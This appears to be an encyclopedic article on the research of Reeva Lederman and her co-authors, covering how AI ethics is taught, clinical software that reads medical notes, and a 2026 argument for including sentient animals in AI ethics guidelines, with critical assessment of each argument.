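Many of the people who build such systems first meet these questions at university. CAIDE's course for computer science students, The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, had 169 students in 2021. By 2024, when Coghlan was leading it, it had 400, according to the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics' *2024 Annual Report*. Universities widely agreed that they should teach the subject, but few researchers had examined how. Late in 2023, Minna Paltiel of Melbourne Law School (the first author), Cheong, Coghlan and Lederman reviewed the existing literature in *Approaches and Models for Teaching Digital Ethics in Information Systems Courses*.

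They compared three ways of including ethics in a degree: running a separate ethics unit, building ethics into technical subjects, or doing both. In a separate unit, a specialist can teach moral theories properly, though students may come to see ethics as separate from their real work. If ethics is built into technical subjects, a database class might discuss who should be able to see a patient's record while designing the table that holds it. That makes the relevance of ethics obvious, but it requires a database lecturer who is willing and able to teach it.

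The team also looked at learning theories, interdisciplinary courses and the moral theories teachers use. They cite work on Confucian ethics, the African idea of ubuntu and Aboriginal philosophy as well as the usual European traditions. They concluded that good teaching will probably combine several approaches, and that universities may need to adapt it to different jobs and industries.

This advice is sensible, but it does little to help a department with a fixed timetable decide which kind of course to run. This is partly because the paper is a narrative review, in which researchers select and interpret relevant work instead of collecting every study that meets set criteria. The method suits a varied literature but cannot establish which kind of course works best. That would require comparing what students do after different kinds of teaching. Such comparisons are possible, since Paltiel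 and colleagues cite a randomised trial of research ethics training in working laboratories.

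## Recent work on AI in clinical decisions and on animals in AI ethics guidelines (2022–2026)

In 2022 Lederman returned to a question from her whiteboard studies, what hospital staff need from an information system, and applied it to AI. Hospitals now keep records electronically, but much of the useful detail is in notes that doctors and nurses type as ordinary text. Researchers in clinical natural language processing have built software to extract this detail since the 1960s, but hospitals use very little of it. In *Tasks as needs*, Lederman, Lederman and Verspoor (2022) blamed the way researchers choose their problems. Reeva Lederman planned the study with Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Melbourne. Asher Lederman reviewed the literature, worked out the case study and wrote the first draft.

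### Software that reads medical notes

Researchers in this field usually start with a task that a computer can do and a test can score, such as finding out from the notes whether a patient smokes. More ambitious systems predict what will happen to the patient or recommend a treatment. Lederman and colleagues call this approach "task as decision", because the software is supposed to reach a conclusion without the clinician. They would rather start with the decision the clinician faces and ask which facts in the notes would help, which they call "task as need". As in Lederman's early work on factories, the opposing view comes from Herbert Simon. His ideal decision-maker gathers and weighs all the relevant information, although he is better known for arguing that real people cannot do this. Clinicians often use rules of thumb and deliberately ignore some of the information they could find.

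The main example of failure is Watson Health, IBM's medical AI platform. IBM invested at least $5 billion in AI for health care and announced more than 50 partnerships with health care providers, but almost none led to useful clinical results. Lederman and colleagues think this was partly because Watson gave clinicians little they could not already find easily, and partly because it did not work well with hospital record systems. Only the first reason supports their argument, since the second is an ordinary technical fault of a kind they consider less important.

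They also appeal to Charles Friedman's "fundamental theorem of biomedical informatics", which holds that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person without it. They infer that software designed to outperform clinicians on its own violates the theorem. This does not follow, because Friedman compared a person who has help with one who has none, which leaves open how well the software would do alone. A program that beat most doctors at reading X-rays could still be useful to them.

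The case study is more persuasive. A doctor in a rehabilitation hospital might have to decide whether a patient with heart failure can go home. One existing system searches notes for phrases such as "skips medicines", and another looks for signs of unstable housing or poor social support. Their designers used these signs to model which patients would return to hospital. But a patient may also return because the ward had too few nurses or because nobody coordinated care after discharge, and the notes may not show either problem. The case study draws on research into discharge planning that Lederman did with two other colleagues in 2017.

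A doctor on the ward may ask why a patient should keep a bed when four people are waiting in the emergency department, and how the hospital can make sure that the patient leaves in better health than on arrival. Lederman and colleagues outline a tool to help with such discharge decisions. The doctor chooses the factors that matter and a standard of comparison. The software searches the notes for each factor, such as the number of visits from family and friends, and shows whether the patient is doing better or worse than average. It then adds up the points for and against discharge.

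The total is also a score, so the tool differs less from the systems they criticize than the two labels suggest. But the doctor can see what went into the total. If the daughter who usually visits was abroad that week, the doctor can disregard the low number of visits. The doctor could not do this if the screen showed only a 23% risk of readmission. Lederman and colleagues did not build or test the tool, and they wanted clinicians to help design any real version.

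They recommended more modest tasks partly because clinical software in 2022 still had trouble with misspellings, ambiguous words and the order of events. That part of their case is now dated, since large language models handle all of these much better. But designers still have to find out what doctors need to know, and some later researchers have started by asking them. For *Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks* (2025), a team had 16 medical experts identify the tasks in a doctor's daily work, and confirmed the relevance of the resulting 22 tasks in a survey of licensed physicians.

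Lederman's next publication on decision support was a 2025 scoping review of health professionals' experiences with it in mental health. A scoping review maps the research on a subject and does not usually measure how well a treatment or tool works. Mental health is a difficult area for software that reads notes, because a program can find only what someone wrote down. Hudson, Phan and Randall (2026), in *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health*, point out that care depends heavily on the relationship with the patient and on subtle nonverbal cues. They expect the use of AI to depend on whether clinicians trust it and know who is responsible for its advice.

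### Animals in existing guidelines

In Lederman's most recent work on AI ethics, *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) argue that general guidelines on AI should cover sentient animals, those that can feel pleasure or pain. Coghlan, Lederman's regular co-author at CAIDE, and Christine Parker, of Melbourne Law School, had already written about the subject together, including a 2023 framework of the ways AI can harm animals, so much of the philosophy comes from their earlier work.

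Governments, companies and professional bodies have issued hundreds of AI ethics guidelines, most of them voluntary. Few mention animals. Owe and Baum found no attention to any nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of principles, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Yip Fai and Singer (2023), in *AI ethics*, name the Serbian government's guidelines of March 2023 as an exception. Coghlan and colleagues looked at well-known examples rather than attempting a new count. The table summarizes these examples along with the EU's AI Act, a binding law.

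| Document | What it contains about animals |
|---|---|
| G20, Microsoft and Google guidelines | No explicit reference |
| Australia's AI Ethics Principles | "Human, societal and environmental wellbeing", but no mention of animals |
| OECD AI Principles | Well-being for "people and planet", but no mention of animals |
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Animal welfare in the preamble; a core value on the environment and ecosystems |
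| Ethically Aligned Design, by the engineering body IEEE | A mention in the introductory material, none in the principles |
| Montréal Declaration (2017) | A core principle on the well-being of "all sentient beings" |
| European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (2019) | A request to consider risks to animals |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Environmental protection as an objective, but no mention of animals |
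| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | "Non-human welfare" as an example of a systemic risk |

Promoting "environmental wellbeing" does not always protect animals, and the two can conflict. For example, conservationists use automated traps that recognise an invasive species and poison it. If a trap kills a feral cat, the local environment may benefit, but the cat may suffer badly.

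The Montréal Declaration, the product of public deliberations at the Université de Montréal, gives animals more prominence than most guidelines do. The first of its ten principles requires that AI "permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings", and it also limits people's pursuit of their own preferences where this would harm other sentient beings. The EU code, a voluntary document to help companies comply with the AI Act, is much briefer on this subject. Its phrase about non-human welfare was added after people argued that the risks should include risks to animals, but the phrase does not name animals, and a company could read it as referring to the welfare of AI systems.

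### Objections to including animals

Coghlan and colleagues make their case by answering five objections. The easiest to answer is that AI does not significantly affect animals. Farm software can work out how much to feed an animal from its weight and eating habits, and can listen for coughing day and night. It may catch diseases that a farmer would miss, but it may also help a company keep far more animals in one building with fewer people to check on them. A trap that misidentifies its target can poison a protected species. The farming examples are enough to defeat the objection, but the Neuralink example is weak. Animals suffered and died during the development of the company's brain implants, mainly because a medical device was being tested on them, and AI had little to do with it.

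Another possible objection is that people have no duty to protect or help animals. Coghlan and colleagues reply that sentient animals matter in themselves. Torturing a dog wrongs the dog itself, unlike smashing a computer, which wrongs at most its owner. People also have special duties to animals that depend on them, such as pets and livestock. Finally, protecting animals can protect people, since some kinds of farming raise the risk of new pandemics.

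Some philosophers, following Kant, hold that only rational beings matter in themselves. Coghlan and colleagues answer that some people with severe mental impairments are not rational either, yet surely matter. The paper does not discuss the reply a Kantian could make, that those people still belong to a rational species. But the case for mentioning animals in guidelines does not depend on refuting Kant, because laws against cruelty are already based on the idea that hurting an animal requires a good reason.

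A bigger practical gap is that the guideline does not make clear which animals it covers. Coghlan and colleagues name mammals, birds, reptiles and "perhaps other animal groups", but not fish or shrimp, which people farm in far greater numbers than cattle. A company that makes AI for salmon farms would need to know whether the guideline applied to it.

Many people accept that animals matter but think human needs nearly always come first. The philosopher Mary Midgley called this attitude "relative dismissal". Coghlan and colleagues reply that badly injuring a dog or a monkey requires a much stronger reason than injuring a jellyfish, if jellyfish feel nothing. They agree with Midgley that showing compassion does not use it up, and note that early defenders of animals also campaigned for women and children. What is good for animals is often good for people too. For example, AI simulations of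 the human body could replace animal experiments that poorly predict how people will react.

This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore animals altogether, but it is less helpful when human and animal interests conflict. If automated confinement made pork cheaper and pigs' lives worse, for example, poorer families would benefit. Coghlan and colleagues do not claim that people and animals have equal moral value, but they offer no method for weighing their interests. Guidelines on privacy and safety also lack a method for weighing competing interests, and organisations still find them worth writing.

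A more political objection is that people disagree much more about how to treat animals than about how to treat each other, so a government that takes a position may seem to impose some citizens' morality on the rest. Coghlan and colleagues answer that a disputed view can still be right, and that respecting other people's beliefs does not require silence when someone faces serious harm. A critic could accept both points and still ask why a government department should be the one to take sides.

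Their practical reply is better. Public support for protecting animals is growing, and guideline writers can choose a moderate position that more people will accept. They can also adapt it to their own field, so a pharmaceutical body could concentrate on replacing animal experiments. The drawback is vagueness. Coghlan and colleagues suggest that technology companies might promise not to develop AI that would "unnecessarily and unjustifiably harm animals". The owner of an intensive pig farm could sincerely agree to that wording, believing that affordable meat makes the harm necessary.

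### Ethics washing and the invisibility of animals

The hardest objection comes from critics who think AI ethics guidelines are useless or worse. They accuse companies of "ethics washing", or publishing admirable principles to avoid scrutiny and delay regulation. If guidelines have failed to protect people, there seems little point in adding animals. Coghlan and colleagues concede much of this. They cite a study in which a code of ethics had no immediate influence on how engineers and students answered ethical questions, and they accept that many companies, perhaps most, will take animals seriously only if the law requires it.

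Coghlan and colleagues reply that people overlook animals to a remarkable degree. The writer Carol Adams called the animal an "absent referent" in talk about meat, because people discuss the meal without thinking of the animal that died for it. Coghlan and colleagues see the guidelines as another example of this invisibility, and think that leaving animals out may also help to maintain it. Someone who designs a feeding system and never sees animals discussed as a moral concern is less likely to ask how the system will affect them. They therefore think it is more important to bring animals into public view than to deny companies a chance to look good.

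The existing guidelines support the claim that animals are invisible in them, but there is less reason to think that mentioning animals will change what developers do. The study of engineers and students suggests that it will not, though it tested only the immediate effect. Coghlan and colleagues warn that vague or unserious references could undermine the protection of animals or waste a chance to provide it. Their argument therefore supports a serious discussion of animals, and the EU code's single phrase probably does not qualify.

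A stronger reply available to them is that voluntary guidelines can shape later rules. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines informed negotiations over the AI Act, and people later used them to argue for including non-human welfare in the 2025 code. This is real influence, but it took six years, and the 2025 code is also voluntary.

Employees may also be able to use guidelines to hold their company to its commitments. Coghlan and colleagues point to Google staff who cited the company's public pledges when they protested against Project Maven, a US military AI project. But Google published its promise not to build AI weapons in June 2018, after the protest had begun, and dropped it in 2025. The answer to this objection therefore works better for governments and professional bodies, whose guidelines can become binding rules, than for companies, which can withdraw their own.

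### Suggested changes to guidelines

Coghlan and colleagues want guideline writers to state plainly that many animals are sentient and deserve respect for their own sake, and to discuss this at enough length to show they mean it. They recommend including examples of both harm and benefit, such as vivid virtual experiences of wild animals that could reduce the number kept in zoos. Coghlan and Parker had argued in 2024 for a broad view of animal welfare that includes good states of mind as well as freedom from pain and hunger.

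They also suggest applying familiar principles to animals, and think an animal welfare group could work out the details. "Do no harm" applies to a cow as easily as to a person. Explainability is harder to apply because a cow cannot understand why a machine has reduced its feed, so the principle would have to mean that a vet or an inspector can find out the reason.

Developers could learn what animals prefer by watching how the animals behave around the technology. They could also consult welfare experts and advocacy groups that have no financial interest in the result. The most ambitious proposal is to create bodies that would guard animals' interests when companies collect data about animals or train AI for uses such as farming. These bodies would be inspired by the committees that review scientific experiments on animals. Many countries require scientists to submit their research to such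 committees, but critics still consider the committees too soft. Bodies that companies were free to ignore would probably achieve less.

### Research handbook and aged care

Lederman was still a professor in June 2026, when the University of Melbourne credited her with 156 scholarly works and 19 projects.

In 2025 she and Kathleen Gray published the *Research Handbook on Health Information Systems*, a 416-page book for researchers in her original field. They edited it and wrote the introduction. Edward Elgar Publishing says the book aims to explain theories and methods that can help researchers design and carry out good studies. The contributors come from fields including engineering, psychology and sociology. The first four chapters, as listed by EconBiz, cover activity theory, affordance theory, cognitive-socio-technical theory and complexity science.

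Another chapter, *The Technological Capital for Health Information Systems model of eHealth literacy* (2025), deals with how people find their way around health information systems and draws partly on Marxist theory. In the chapter *One digital health* (2025), Benis, Tamburis and colleagues want digital health researchers to consider human medicine, veterinary medicine and ecology together.

Lederman also studies technology in aged care homes. *Reeva Lederman*, an online bibliography of her computing papers, lists work from 2020 to 2023 on virtual reality for residents and on social robots. She published two conference papers in 2025. One is an ethnographic study of social activities in long-term care, and the other is about language barriers in the homes and what designers of translation technology should consider.
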